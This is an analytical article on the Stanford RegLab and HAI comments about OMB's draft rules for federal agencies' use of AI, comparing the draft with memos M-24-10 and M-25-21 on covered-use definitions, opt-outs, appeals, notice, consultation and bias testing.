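# Stanford RegLab and HAI comments on the White House budget office's draft rules for federal AI use

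## The draft memo and the two Stanford letters

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House agency that prepares the president's budget and oversees how federal agencies manage their money, staff and technology. On 1 November 2023 it published a draft memo on how those agencies may use artificial intelligence and invited public comment. Two of the replies came from Stanford University scholars writing with former government officials. In the Stanford RegLab letter (2023), six authors welcomed the draft but warned that its broad definitions and uniform procedures would hold back useful, low-risk AI. Three of them joined four others in a separate letter supporting open-source code. OMB issued its final memo, M-24-10, in March 2024 and replaced it with M-25-21 about a year later.

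### How the memo binds agencies

An OMB memo is an order that agency heads must follow. It does not bind companies or private citizens, and Congress does not vote on it. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the draft memo from Shalanda Young, OMB's director at the time, applied to nearly every federal agency, including independent regulators that a 2020 executive order on government AI had left out. It excluded AI inside national security systems and exempted the intelligence agencies from the risk procedures. The draft covered only the government's own AI, not the rules that agencies write for AI used by others.

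OMB drew its authority from an executive order and two statutes. The most immediate source was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the draft appeared. Biden ordered each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer to oversee its AI use, and OMB to issue guidance. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress directed OMB to send every agency head a memo on the use of AI and required agencies to publish their plans for complying. In the Advancing American AI Act, Congress required most agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and let OMB's director address any other concern relevant to appropriate use.

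One commenter doubted that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could lawfully make an agency stop using AI that broke the memo's rules. In its published response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB based this power on the two statutes and on its much older authority to set binding policy for federal information technology. Other commenters asked OMB to go further and make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB would not commit to that in advance. The instruction is therefore binding, but its enforcement is fairly soft. Agencies publish plans, list their AI uses and report exceptions, and OMB decides case by case what to do about an agency that falls short.

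The draft requires agencies to check each use of AI against two definitions. Rights-impacting AI is, roughly, AI whose output affects a decision about someone's rights, opportunities or access to services. Safety-impacting AI could affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Young added lists of presumed uses, for which AI counts as covered unless the Chief AI Officer makes a documented determination that the particular system does not meet the definition. Agencies must follow the minimum practices for covered AI, which range from a written impact assessment before launch to a way for people to contest the result. Agencies had until 1 August 2024 to comply or stop using the AI until it did comply. OMB could grant a temporary extension, and a Chief AI Officer could waive particular practices if following them would increase overall risk or unacceptably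 impede critical operations.

The public had about five weeks to respond. The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) set a deadline of 5 December and listed eight questions. These included which presumed uses to add, remove or revise, and whether the minimum practices made a suitable baseline for all agencies and all covered AI. The RegLab authors had most to offer on those questions. OMB received 208 written submissions and turned down requests for more time. It issued M-24-10 and its response document on 28 March 2024. On 3 April 2025, by then under President Trump, it rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21. Anything the Stanford authors had gained in the first memo would therefore last only if the new administration kept it.

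### Who wrote the letters

RegLab is Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab, which works with government agencies on data science and machine learning. Its director, the law professor Daniel Ho, signed both letters. Ho was advising the Department of Labor on responsible AI and had helped lead a study of AI in federal agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another leader of that study, had been a California Supreme Court justice and co-written a widely used casebook on administrative law.

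The other signatories of the RegLab letter had all worked in or with government. Gerald Ray spent more than 30 years at the Social Security Administration and helped run its appeals operation. Amy Perez was a timeliness supervisor in the Labor Department's unemployment insurance office and had worked on process automation in Colorado. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, helped found the United States Digital Service, a federal technology team, and wrote *Recoding America*, a book on why government gets technology wrong. Kit Rodolfa, RegLab's research director, had directed digital analytics for a White House office.

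Ho, Pahlka and Rodolfa signed the open-source letter of 4 December. Stanford Law School's *Policy Experts from SLS's RegLab Provide Input to Congress and OMB* lists the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, the former US chief technology officer Todd Park and the former US chief data scientist DJ Patil among the other signatories. The technology publisher Timothy O'Reilly also signed. Two days later, Ho raised some of the same concerns before a House subcommittee and urged Congress to give Chief AI Officers the flexibility and resources to plan for the long term.

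It is not quite clear in whose name the first letter was sent. It carries RegLab's letterhead, but its authors state that they write in their "individual capacity". The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published both letters, and its *Responses to OMB's Request for Comment on Draft Policy Guidance* (2023) presents the first as sent on behalf of RegLab and describes only the open-source signatories as writing for themselves. The discrepancy does not affect the argument. It matters more that RegLab was already working with the Labor Department on AI for benefits examination. The authors disclosed this work as relevant experience, and it was, but it also gave the lab a stake in how much the rules would burden such projects.

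### What the RegLab authors wanted

The six authors argued that procedure should be proportionate to risk, and that the draft came close to prescribing the same procedures for every use of AI in "government benefits or services". They did not ask OMB to abandon the minimum practices. They reasoned that benefit agencies decide enormous numbers of cases with old technology and much manual work, so people already suffer from delay and error. Some AI tools, such as software that turns scanned forms into text or finds evidence in a long file, could reduce that suffering at little risk. But if officials must put such a tool through the procedures meant for an AI that decides claims, many will, in the authors' view, not use it, and the delays and errors will continue.

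On this view, keeping AI out is not automatically the safe choice. The authors feared that red tape would weaken state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its own programmes well, and widen the gap between what public agencies and private firms can do. The argument is weakest in its prediction about officials, because no agency had yet worked under the rules in November 2023 and the authors had to argue from how agencies had behaved under earlier ones.

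They praised much of the draft. They supported the Chief AI Officers but warned that the officers would achieve little without authority, staff and money. They thought the proposed AI governance boards would work better with operations staff and outside experts on them. They welcomed the requirement for agency-wide AI strategies, because RegLab's research had found that agencies carried out two earlier executive orders on AI, and the AI in Government Act, inconsistently. They also backed the draft's advice that agencies keep rights to their data when they buy AI, and its call for agencies to request resources through the budget.

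They most strongly supported testing AI under real conditions. A system built on one hospital's patients can perform far worse at another, and staff may rely on its advice too heavily or ignore it. Laboratory benchmarks won't reveal either problem. With the Labor Department, they wrote, such testing had meant a randomised comparison of how claims examiners work with an AI system. This standard is demanding enough that the RegLab letter is hard to read as a general plea for less oversight.

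### The evidence on delay and error

To show how badly benefit systems can perform without AI, the authors wrote that unemployment insurance paid 97% of applications on time before the COVID-19 pandemic, but that the share fell below 60% as claims surged.

The Department of Labor, in its plan *Building Resilience* (2024), counts a first payment as on time if it arrives within 14 days of the first week for which a claimant can receive benefits, or within 21 days in states that have no waiting week. The acceptable on-time share is 87%. Other reports confirm the collapse, though 97% looks a little high as a starting point. According to NBC Chicago, which used Labor Department data, about 7% of recipients waited more than three weeks for their first payment in January 2020, which would put the on-time share near 93%. By that summer, about half of applicants were waiting too long. Pew Charitable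 Trusts' *Unemployment Payments Weeks Late in Nearly Every State* (2020) reports that 44 states and the District of Columbia paid at least 90% of claims within three weeks before the pandemic, and that none did by December 2020.

The delays were long as well as common. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022) found that at least 6.2 million workers waited a month or more for pandemic-related benefits, and that 48 of 53 state agencies failed to pay regular claims on time in the year after Congress expanded the programme. The problem continued after the emergency. The Labor Department's *Building Resilience* reported an on-time share of 61.2% in fiscal 2022 and 69.1% in fiscal 2023. The department also cited research from the pandemic in which workers who waited more than a month cut their spending sharply compared with those who waited less. The authors were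 right on the narrow point that delay harms claimants.

It is harder to say how much of the delay better technology would have prevented. In *Unemployment Insurance*, GAO, Congress's audit office, looked at six states where new claims in March to May 2020 ran from about 10 to almost 25 times the level of a year before. Officials there were short of experienced staff after years of low unemployment, and had to launch unfamiliar federal programmes at the same time. Many states still relied on computer systems from the 1970s, but five of the six in GAO's sample had already modernised theirs and struggled anyway. States with newer systems launched two of the emergency programmes 15 and 8 days sooner on average, a modest gain next to delays of a month or more.

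The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General estimated that, in four states, 42.4% of the money paid under two emergency programmes between March and September 2020 went out improperly, some of it to likely fraudsters. A faster system that checked less would have improved the authors' figure but increased the share of improper payments.

Their other figure needs more correction. They wrote that human decisions about eligibility for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food-assistance scheme, "exhibit errors 44% of the time". The Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2023), the Agriculture Department's official table, does give a national rate of 44.12% for fiscal 2022. But this is the case and procedural error rate, which is narrower than "decisions of eligibility" suggests. The Food and Nutrition Service explains that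 it covers only cases in which a state denied, terminated or suspended a household's benefits. A separate payment error rate covers households that received benefits.

The measure also covers more than wrong decisions. A case counts as an error if the state reached the right decision but sent a late or unclear notice, or failed to follow a required procedure. The Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the overall fiscal 2023 rate of 44.5%. The decision was inaccurate in 17% of cases. Notices were inaccurate in 18% and not specific, clear or understandable in 15%, and the state sent no notice in 7%. These figures overlap because one case can fail in several ways. About one in six of these adverse decisions was therefore wrong, but a reader of the letter would assume that nearly half of all eligibility decisions were.

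The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) misread the same number more badly, taking state rates above 50% to mean that more than half of eligible applicants and participants in those states had wrongly lost or failed to get benefits.

One wrong decision in six is still a poor record, and the record in unemployment insurance is comparable. Labor Department audits found that 12.4% of the claims states denied in 2022 over how the worker had left the job were wrongly denied. The broader argument that human decisions make a weak baseline holds up on the smaller numbers, but the breakdown also complicates it. Many of the failures counted in the 44% involved not telling people clearly and promptly what the state had decided, and OMB wanted to secure that kind of procedural protection for decisions involving AI.

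A further difficulty with both figures is that states run these programmes. When commenters asked the Office of Management and Budget to extend its rules to state and local administration of federally funded programmes, it answered that federal financial assistance lay outside the memo's scope. The draft would not have bound the state offices whose delays and errors were cited in the letter. It could have affected them indirectly, through tools that a federal agency develops for states to use. The Labor Department's prototypes with RegLab, which are meant to help states automate parts of claims processing, may be an example. The letter's federal examples, including Social Security disability appeals and the processing of paper tax returns, are much more directly relevant to the memo.

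## Which uses of AI the rules cover

Most of the RegLab authors' fears depended on how much OMB's two definitions covered. In the draft, AI was rights-impacting if its output "serves as a basis for" a decision or action with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's or community's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. Young counted "government benefits or privileges" among those services. This is a low bar, because a decision on a benefit claim can have dozens of bases, such as a scanned doctor's letter.

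The draft rules also covered AI through a list of presumed uses, which had eleven headings for rights-impacting AI, from facial matching in law enforcement to mortgage underwriting. AI fell under a heading if an agency used it to "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome. One heading covered decisions about access to, eligibility for or revocation of "government benefits or services", which OMB did not define. The list was not exhaustive, so AI that was not on it could still meet the general definition.

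### The three edits and the reasons for them

The Stanford RegLab and HAI comments proposed three changes. AI would be rights-impacting only if its output was "the principal basis" for a decision. The test for uses presumed to be covered would become "control or substantially influence". The benefits category would include only "significant" benefits or services, or OMB would instead define a narrower set of high-risk programmes.

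The comments began with the range of programmes the draft rules might cover, including campsite permits, the price a postal clerk charges for a parcel, about 40,000 science grant applications a year, inspections of farms and drug plants, more than 600,000 patent applications a year, unemployment claims and more than 700,000 tax audits. The tax audits and unemployment claims do not help the argument. The choice of whom to audit would have stayed on OMB's list whatever happened to the benefits heading, because a separate heading covered it, and states, not federal agencies, decide unemployment claims. Campsite permits and parcel prices are much better examples, because they are plainly government services and few people would want an impact assessment for either.

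AI can do different jobs within one programme, and many of the most promising uses assist staff who still make the final decision. As of 2023, according to the comments, the tax service still had people typing in digits from paper returns, and 10.2 million returns were waiting. The Postal Service began using software to read characters in 1965.

OMB's answer to both points was to let Chief AI Officers exempt a system by making a determination, but the authors doubted that many would do so. They argued that an official who exempts a system risks scrutiny or sanctions, while one who applies every practice risks only delay. As evidence they cited Pahlka's account of modern GPS satellites that ran outdated software because someone had misread an offhand example in policy guidance as a requirement. That story is about reading guidance too strictly, which is not quite the same as refusing to sign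 an exemption, but the argument about incentives is plausible without it.

Their legal argument rested on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976 that itself concerned Social Security disability benefits. The government had stopped George Eldridge's payments after reviewing written evidence, and Eldridge argued that the Constitution required a hearing first. The Court disagreed. To decide how much procedure is due, it weighed three factors:

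- what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong decision, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguards.

Eldridge could recover the lost payments after a later win, and medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, so a hearing afterwards was enough.

The second factor matters most for AI. A disability claimant has a lot to lose whether the AI reads scanned forms or recommends denials, but extra procedure for the form reader would prevent few wrong decisions and cost a great deal across a huge caseload. OMB's rule applied the same practices to both uses once they counted as rights-impacting. The argument for treating them differently is good as policy but weaker as law, because *Mathews* sets only the constitutional minimum and OMB was free to require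 more. The Court also judged procedures by how they work in ordinary cases rather than exceptional ones, which left plenty of room for rules that cover whole categories, provided the categories are sensible.

### The final wording

In M-24-10, Young brought the rules closer to the letter's position on all three points. The Office of Management and Budget explained that some commenters, whom it did not name, had found the definitions broad enough to cover innocuous uses. M-25-21 kept most of the new wording and again tightened the test for presumed uses.

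| Part of the test | Draft memo | RegLab letter | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI's output in the definition | "a basis" | "the principal basis" | "a principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
| Test for presumed uses | "control or meaningfully influence" | "control or substantially influence" | "control or significantly influence" | "a principal basis" |
| Benefits heading | "government benefits or services" | "significant government benefits or services" | "critical government resources or services" | "critical federal services, processes, and benefits" |

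"The principal basis" implies that a decision has one main ground, while "a principal basis" allows for several. If a claims examiner gives equal weight to an AI score and the medical file, the rules would not cover the AI under "the principal basis" but would under "a principal basis." OMB's version also makes it harder for an agency to avoid the rules just by having a person sign the decision.

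Young narrowed the definition in two other ways. The draft had covered effects on communities, but M-24-10 covered only decisions about "a specific individual or entity". AI that helps an agency choose where to open offices could fall outside the definition even if it affects a whole town's access to services. Young also replaced "government benefits or privileges" with "critical government resources or services", with examples such as healthcare, public housing and social services. OMB still did not define "critical", but campsite permits would be hard to fit under the new wording.

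M-24-10's list of presumed uses includes AI that significantly influences an outcome, but its definition covers only AI that is a principal basis for one. An agency would need a determination to exempt AI that is on the list but outside the definition. So the paperwork that RegLab and HAI objected to was still required for some of the assistive tools they most wanted to protect.

### Disability appeals as a test case

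The letter's most detailed example is the handling of Social Security disability appeals. It describes AI that turns paper documents into text, summarises, searches or translates files, groups cases to set the order in which an adjudicator decides them, or checks draft decisions for errors. OMB did not rule on any of these uses, so whether the rules cover them depends on how one reads the draft's wording.

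Digitising documents is the easiest case. Under the draft, the text the software produces could count as "a basis" for the decision, because the adjudicator relies on it. Under M-24-10, the principal basis is the medical evidence, not the software's transcription of it. Search is similar. A summary is more likely to count as a principal basis, because an adjudicator with a long file and little time may read the summary and skip the file. If that happens regularly, the summary has become a principal basis for the decision, even if the agency did not intend it to.

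A tool that flags errors in a draft decision could easily be "a basis" for changing it. The tool probably isn't a principal basis if a person then checks the file. But it may well "significantly influence" the outcome, as intended, so under M-24-10 the agency might need a determination.

The Stanford comments were less convincing about software that sets the order in which benefit claims are decided. They included it among the uses that it made little sense to treat as "equally 'rights-impacting'". Yet the software's output would be the main reason one claimant gets a decision before another, and waiting months can materially affect access to benefits. The comments themselves opened with the harm that delay does to claimants. Even the final wording of the rules may cover this use, and it probably should.

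The draft covered AI that recommends denying a claim, and M-24-10 still does if the adjudicator gives the recommendation real weight. Under the edit proposed in the comments, the agency could have argued that the adjudicator's judgement was *the* principal basis for the decision and that the AI was therefore exempt. The commenters almost certainly did not want that result. They wanted OMB to treat AI that makes determinations differently from AI that reads forms, and OMB's wording does this better than their edit would have.

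The authors also warned against making agencies search "the entire software stack" to put human review on low-risk tools. But the draft applied its requirements to the functions that use AI, not to the whole information system around them, and it excluded software that only follows rules written by people. A form reader would not have brought the rest of the appeals software under the rules. This limit did not exempt the form reader itself, because OMB also said that being technically simple did not stop a tool from counting as AI. Agencies still had to examine each AI component, and many could have remained covered under the draft's definition.

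### What OMB refused and what it added

The comments from Stanford RegLab and HAI criticized a "binary rule", in which AI triggers either all the procedures for rights-impacting systems or none of them. Other commenters proposed risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act, with separate rules for high, limited and low risk. The Office of Management and Budget rejected tiers, calling its own method "more streamlined". It had already identified the uses it presumed to be high-risk and saw no need for further levels. It also rejected a proposal to replace the general definition with an exhaustive list, because agencies do too many different things and the risk depends heavily on context. That is a fair objection to a fixed list, but risk that varies with context is also a reason to have more than two levels of procedure.

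OMB expanded some of the lists, adding AI that copies a person's likeness or voice without consent, identifies people biometrically in public spaces, or monitors tenants in public housing. The draft had listed translation only under immigration. M-24-10 gave it a separate heading, which covered official communications that call for a legally binding response and live interpreting without a competent interpreter present. The RegLab authors had classed document translation as a low-risk aid. Translating a medical record for an adjudicator would probably still fall outside the new heading, but interpreting at a hearing could fall inside it.

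OMB also made exemptions more visible. Some commenters thought Chief AI Officers would have too much freedom to waive the rules, and suggested publishing waivers, reviewing them regularly, limiting their duration or abolishing them. OMB required each agency to certify every year that its waivers and determinations were still valid, and to publish a summary of each one with its justification. Chief AI Officers could not delegate decisions on waivers or determinations, and had to report each decision to OMB within 30 days.

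Publicity could well worsen the reluctance described in the RegLab comments, because a Chief AI Officer has to publicly defend exempting a tool but not making staff complete unnecessary assessments. However, once one agency has published its reasons for exempting a form reader, other agencies can use them as a model. Young also let officers make one determination for a group of closely related systems with substantially identical risks, so they don't have to repeat the work for each system. The trade-off seems reasonable for waivers, which let an agency skip safeguards for AI that meets the definition, but a yearly certificate is harder to justify for a form reader that never met it.

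### The case for a broad definition

Some commenters wanted OMB to cover more applications, such as predicting where crimes will happen, and whole fields, such as any use of AI in healthcare. Their best argument is that AI can shape a decision without formally making it. OMB recognised automation bias, people's tendency to favour a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Its description of AI risk, kept in all three memos, includes AI that "merely informs" a decision and AI that silently declines to act in the background. A definition that depends on whether AI is the principal basis for a decision leaves some of those risks outside the minimum practices.

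Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on federal AI policy in the Biden White House, raised a practical objection in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. High-impact AI is often one part of a process that also involves people, and it "can be really hard to tell" whether the AI is a principal basis for the result. It is much easier to tell whether the AI is part of the process at all. Friedler suggested that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the definition "extremely narrow".

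Friedler is right about which line is easier to draw, but a rule for everything in the decision process would again cover the form reader, the search tool and the letter's other examples. An explicit list of exempt functions, such as digitising and search, might have met both concerns better than an adjective did. The RegLab authors asked OMB to distinguish between types of AI, but none of their three edits would have added such a list to the memo.

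### High-impact AI and the inventories

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights, access to important services, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Human oversight does not by itself take AI out of the category. In a footnote that comes very close to the letter's argument, OMB added that AI used as part of the process in a high-impact field is not high-impact unless its output is a principal basis for the decision.

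The list of uses presumed to be high-impact changed more than the definition. It no longer includes choosing whom to audit, detecting emotions or deciding child custody, although these uses can still be high-impact if they meet the general definition. The presumption also became rather circular, because AI now falls under one of the list's headings only if it is a principal basis for a decision, which is already the main part of the definition. An official who thinks a tool is not a principal basis could conclude that the presumption never applied and that no determination is necessary.

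M-25-21 also made determinations easier. An "appropriate agency official" can make one and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees it only on request. Agencies must still publish summaries. The Chief AI Officer still grants waivers, and must certify them yearly and report them to OMB within 30 days.

The yearly inventories show how agencies have applied these rules. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses in 2024, or 16.5% of the total, and 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3%. The number rose because agencies reported many more uses overall. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the 2025 total at 3,611, up 105% from an early count of 1,757 for 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*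 (2026) gives a later 2024 total of roughly 2,133, which makes the rise about 69%.

The covered share fell partly because of how uses were reported. NASA went from listing 18 uses to 425, mostly because it began including research projects, and it classed only one use as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

Brookings made a better comparison by matching more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had counted as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 kept the equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies removed the label in more than half of the 32 cases because, they said, the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label. The net change is fairly small, and M-24-10 had already contained the "principal basis" test. Brookings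 gives the 2025 standard as "the principal basis", but OMB wrote "a principal basis". If agency officials make the same mistake, they are applying the edit suggested in the RegLab comments instead of OMB's rule.

The figures for exemptions are less complete. OMB told agencies to report determinations, extensions and waivers in its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024). An early government tally, *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), counted 227 covered uses as of mid-December 2024, of which 206, or about nine in ten, had extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 dropped the extension procedure but gave agencies a new deadline of 3 April 2026.

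FedScoop reported that, for 2025, agencies determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. There does not appear to be a published government-wide total of such determinations for 2024, or of waivers for either year, although OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still required agencies to report waivers.

The 110 determinations suggest that officials will exempt systems even when they have to explain themselves in public. But these determinations were made under the looser 2025 procedure, so the figure does not show how Chief AI Officers would have behaved under M-24-10. The officials who made them also had a motive that the RegLab and HAI comments had not stressed, because an agency that kept the high-impact label had to complete the minimum practices by the April deadline or switch the system off. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline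 hits federal agencies* found that some agencies met the requirements, others reclassified uses and a few seemed to miss the deadline. Some of the reclassified systems may never have belonged in the category, but such a deadline also gives officials a reason to decide that an AI system is not a principal basis for any decision.

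## The procedures required for covered AI

In the 2023 draft, Young told agencies to put all covered AI through an impact assessment, a test in real conditions, an independent evaluation and regular monitoring. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for bias, consult the people affected, notify people harmed by a decision, hear their appeals and, where practicable, let them opt out. Nearly all the Stanford RegLab authors' objections concerned these extra duties, which would most burden agencies that decide huge numbers of individual cases.

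### Opting out

Young wanted agencies to offer people a convenient way to have a human do the work instead of AI, "where practicable and consistent with applicable law". They would have to offer this where people would reasonably expect a human alternative, or where the lack of one would limit access or cause unwarranted harm.

The RegLab and HAI comments use the Postal Service as an example, saying it would be "absurd" to make it let people opt out of digit recognition when they send a letter. They acknowledge that the example is extreme but say the draft might cover it, and they warn that manual review on that scale could threaten the health of the whole postal system.

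The draft's own wording excludes this example. Pulling single letters out of an automated sorting line for a clerk to read is not practicable in any ordinary sense, and hardly anyone who posts a letter expects it. The software that scans a disability claimant's medical records is a better example, because a clerk could type out the file if the claimant objected. Young did not say how much cost or delay would make that impracticable, so a cautious official might keep typists on hand.

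In M-24-10, OMB kept the opt-out and the words "where practicable", but called the option "especially critical" in the situations where the draft had required it. OMB exempted AI used solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. Chief AI Officers could also waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair, for instance because it disadvantaged a protected group, or if offering it would cause the agency undue hardship.

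The hardship waiver partly meets the request in the RegLab and HAI comments. It deals with the typist problem, but an officer has to sign and publish it, whereas the comments called for back-office tools to be exempt from the duty from the start.

They had not asked for the fraud exemption, which is harder to judge. *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023), by Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of automation, cites reporting that software meant to catch welfare fraud often punishes the poor. A claimant wrongly flagged by such software has a strong interest in having a human decide the case. But fraud detection would be useless if fraudsters could opt out of it, so protection for innocent claimants has to come from notice and appeals.

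### Appeals

The draft required agencies to offer "timely human consideration and potential remedy" to anyone who wanted to contest an AI system's negative effects on them. Unlike the opt-out, this requirement had no exception for cases where it was impracticable.

The RegLab authors feared that OMB would make benefit agencies, which already hear appeals, build a second appeals system just for AI. They argued that the volume of human review and appeals had already created a "crisis of due process" in these programmes. They saw no inherent difference between an appeal against a decision made with AI and any other appeal. But they conceded that existing appeals processes might need to adapt, because reviewers can rely too heavily on the AI's initial recommendation.

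OMB granted this request and went slightly beyond it. M-24-10 lets agencies "leverage and expand" an existing appeal or human review, and adds the missing "where practicable". If an agency can't offer an appeal, it must find another way for people to oversee the AI. Expanding an existing process is important because, if the first examiner relied on an AI summary that left out a key test result, an appeal judge who reads only that summary will probably miss it as well.

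### Notice and explanation

Young's draft required agencies, where practicable, to notify people when AI "meaningfully influences the outcome" of a decision about them. It also "strongly encouraged" agencies to explain such decisions. In a footnote, Young accepted that exact explanations are often not technically feasible and asked for a general account of the data, the AI's design and the context of the decision. Young still asked for explanations that were meaningful, useful and simply stated.

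The RegLab authors doubted that agencies could do all of this at once. An accurate description of how a search tool works may still be useless to a claimant. They also noted that agencies must already give reasons for denying a benefit. They argued that an administrative law judge who explains why a claim failed should not also have to explain the search algorithm in the legal research software or the system that assigned the case.

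Stanford RegLab and HAI also found the trigger for notice unclear. Software may calculate the same benefit amount as a clerk would, so it is hard to say whether it has influenced the outcome. And if AI made decisions more accurate, agencies would have to explain them more fully than the less accurate decisions people made without it.

Data & Society wanted OMB to require explanations, and rejected the claim that they were infeasible. American lenders must already give specific and accurate principal reasons when they refuse credit, including when AI informed the refusal. Free software can estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. This works well for a model that scores applicants on inputs such as income and age of debts. It works much less well for the tools that most concerned RegLab, such as search and summarization tools, which have no short list of inputs to rank.

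M-24-10 requires agencies to notify a person when the use of AI "results in an adverse decision or action" about that person, such as a denial of benefits or a finding that a transaction is fraudulent. Agencies don't have to tell successful claimants about the AI. OMB dropped the draft's encouragement to provide explanations and told agencies to follow their existing duties on explanations, essentially as the letter proposed.

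The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted less of what the Stanford comments sought on notice. It narrowed the trigger but removed "where practicable", so an agency could no longer skip the notice because it was difficult to send. It also added a duty to tell people about covered AI when they use a service that relies on it and are likely to be affected by it. The trigger's wording, "results in", leaves some of the old uncertainty in place, since an examiner who denies a claim after reading an AI summary could argue that the medical evidence produced the result. In its response to the comments, OMB rejected requests for more detailed notices on the ground that a "one-size-fits-all notice requirement is impractical", much the same phrase that the Stanford comments had used against the draft.

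The letter also questions how much notices and appeals can achieve, citing a long line of research showing that they are poor at correcting systemic errors in benefit programmes. If software regularly misreads the forms from one hospital, for example, only some of the claimants it harms will appeal, and each judge will see one file, in which the mistake looks like an isolated slip. Even if every appeal succeeded, the software would go on misreading the forms. The letter favours comparing AI-assisted decisions with a representative sample of decisions made without AI.

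They are right that sampling is better at finding this kind of error. But it doesn't help a claimant who has already lost a benefit, so it can't replace an appeal. OMB required something close to both, because agencies also had to repeat their real-world tests at least once a year.

### Consultation

The draft required agencies to consult affected groups "to the extent practicable" while designing, developing and using rights-impacting AI. If the feedback was negative, agencies "must consider not deploying the AI". The Stanford comments predicted that officials would treat any complaint as a reason to stop, and suggested that agencies instead "consider the implications of feedback".

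They also wanted OMB to say who counted as affected. Outsiders can usefully comment on a chatbot, but they probably have little to say about software that digitises forms, which the agency's own staff know far better. For enforcement tools, they gave the example of the tax service having to consult "tax cheats". Their warning about delay is weaker, because they cited a government estimate that major rules took about four years on average, and Young had not asked agencies to make rules. An agency could consult people by watching them use the system, publishing a request for information, collecting feedback forms or holding a listening session.

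OMB addressed the specific complaints in M-24-10. An agency should not use AI if, after weighing the feedback, it finds that the AI would do more harm than good. The agency makes that judgement itself, so one hostile comment is not enough to rule out the AI. In fraud and law enforcement, agencies can consult civil society groups or academics instead of the people under investigation.

But OMB tightened the general duty to consult. It deleted "to the extent practicable", required agencies to seek feedback from the wider public where appropriate, and made them ask how to carry out the minimum practices, including the opt-out. *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*, a list of requests from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and eight other groups, had called for that deletion. Data & Society had warned that understaffed agencies would use the phrase to avoid consulting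 anyone. The RegLab authors also worried about these agencies but drew the opposite conclusion.

OMB also withdrew some reassurance about the Paperwork Reduction Act. The law generally requires a federal agency to get OMB's approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more members of the public, and approval can take months. In a footnote to the draft, Young said agencies did not have to use any form of consultation that needed this approval, provided they gathered adequate input some other way. The RegLab authors asked for clearer and more concrete guidance. The footnote in M-24-10 only encourages agencies to ask OMB whether they need approval, so a team that wants to test a prototype on a few dozen claimants is worse off than under the draft.

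### Bias tests and demographic data

Young required agencies to test whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly differently across demographic groups and address disparities that could cause discrimination or meaningful harm. If an agency could not adequately mitigate a disparity, it "should not use or integrate the AI tool".

The RegLab comments supported the tests but criticized this last rule for not comparing the AI's disparities with those that already existed. They proposed that an agency give up the AI only if the agency could not mitigate the disparity and the AI also failed to "reduce disparities relative to existing baselines".

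Suppose human examiners wrongly deny 12% of eligible claimants in group A and 20% in group B, a gap of 8 percentage points. With an AI tool, the rates fall to 6% and 9%, a gap of 3 points that the agency can't reduce further. If 3 points is still a significant and harmful disparity, the draft bars the agency from using the tool, and the rates return to 12% and 20%. Under the letter's wording, the agency could keep the tool, and fewer eligible claimants in both groups would be wrongly denied.

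But the proposed test also has a gap. If the tool instead wrongly denied 22% of group A and 25% of group B, the disparity would again be 3 points. The tool would pass the comparison even though it wrongly denied people in both groups at higher rates than the examiners had. The letter's sentence alone would not rule out such a tool, but other minimum practices should, because agencies had to show that a tool's benefits outweighed its risks.

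Upturn (2023), a non-profit that works on technology and discrimination, gave a different reason why an agency should not accept a model just because it improves on the old system. It explained that for almost any prediction task, developers can build several models that are equally accurate but produce different disparities. An agency that finds a gap should therefore look for a less discriminatory model before it accepts the one it has. In the invented example, a second model might wrongly deny 6% and 7%. This argument is broadly consistent with the RegLab proposal, which would have allowed the comparison with existing disparities only after adequate mitigation had proved impossible.

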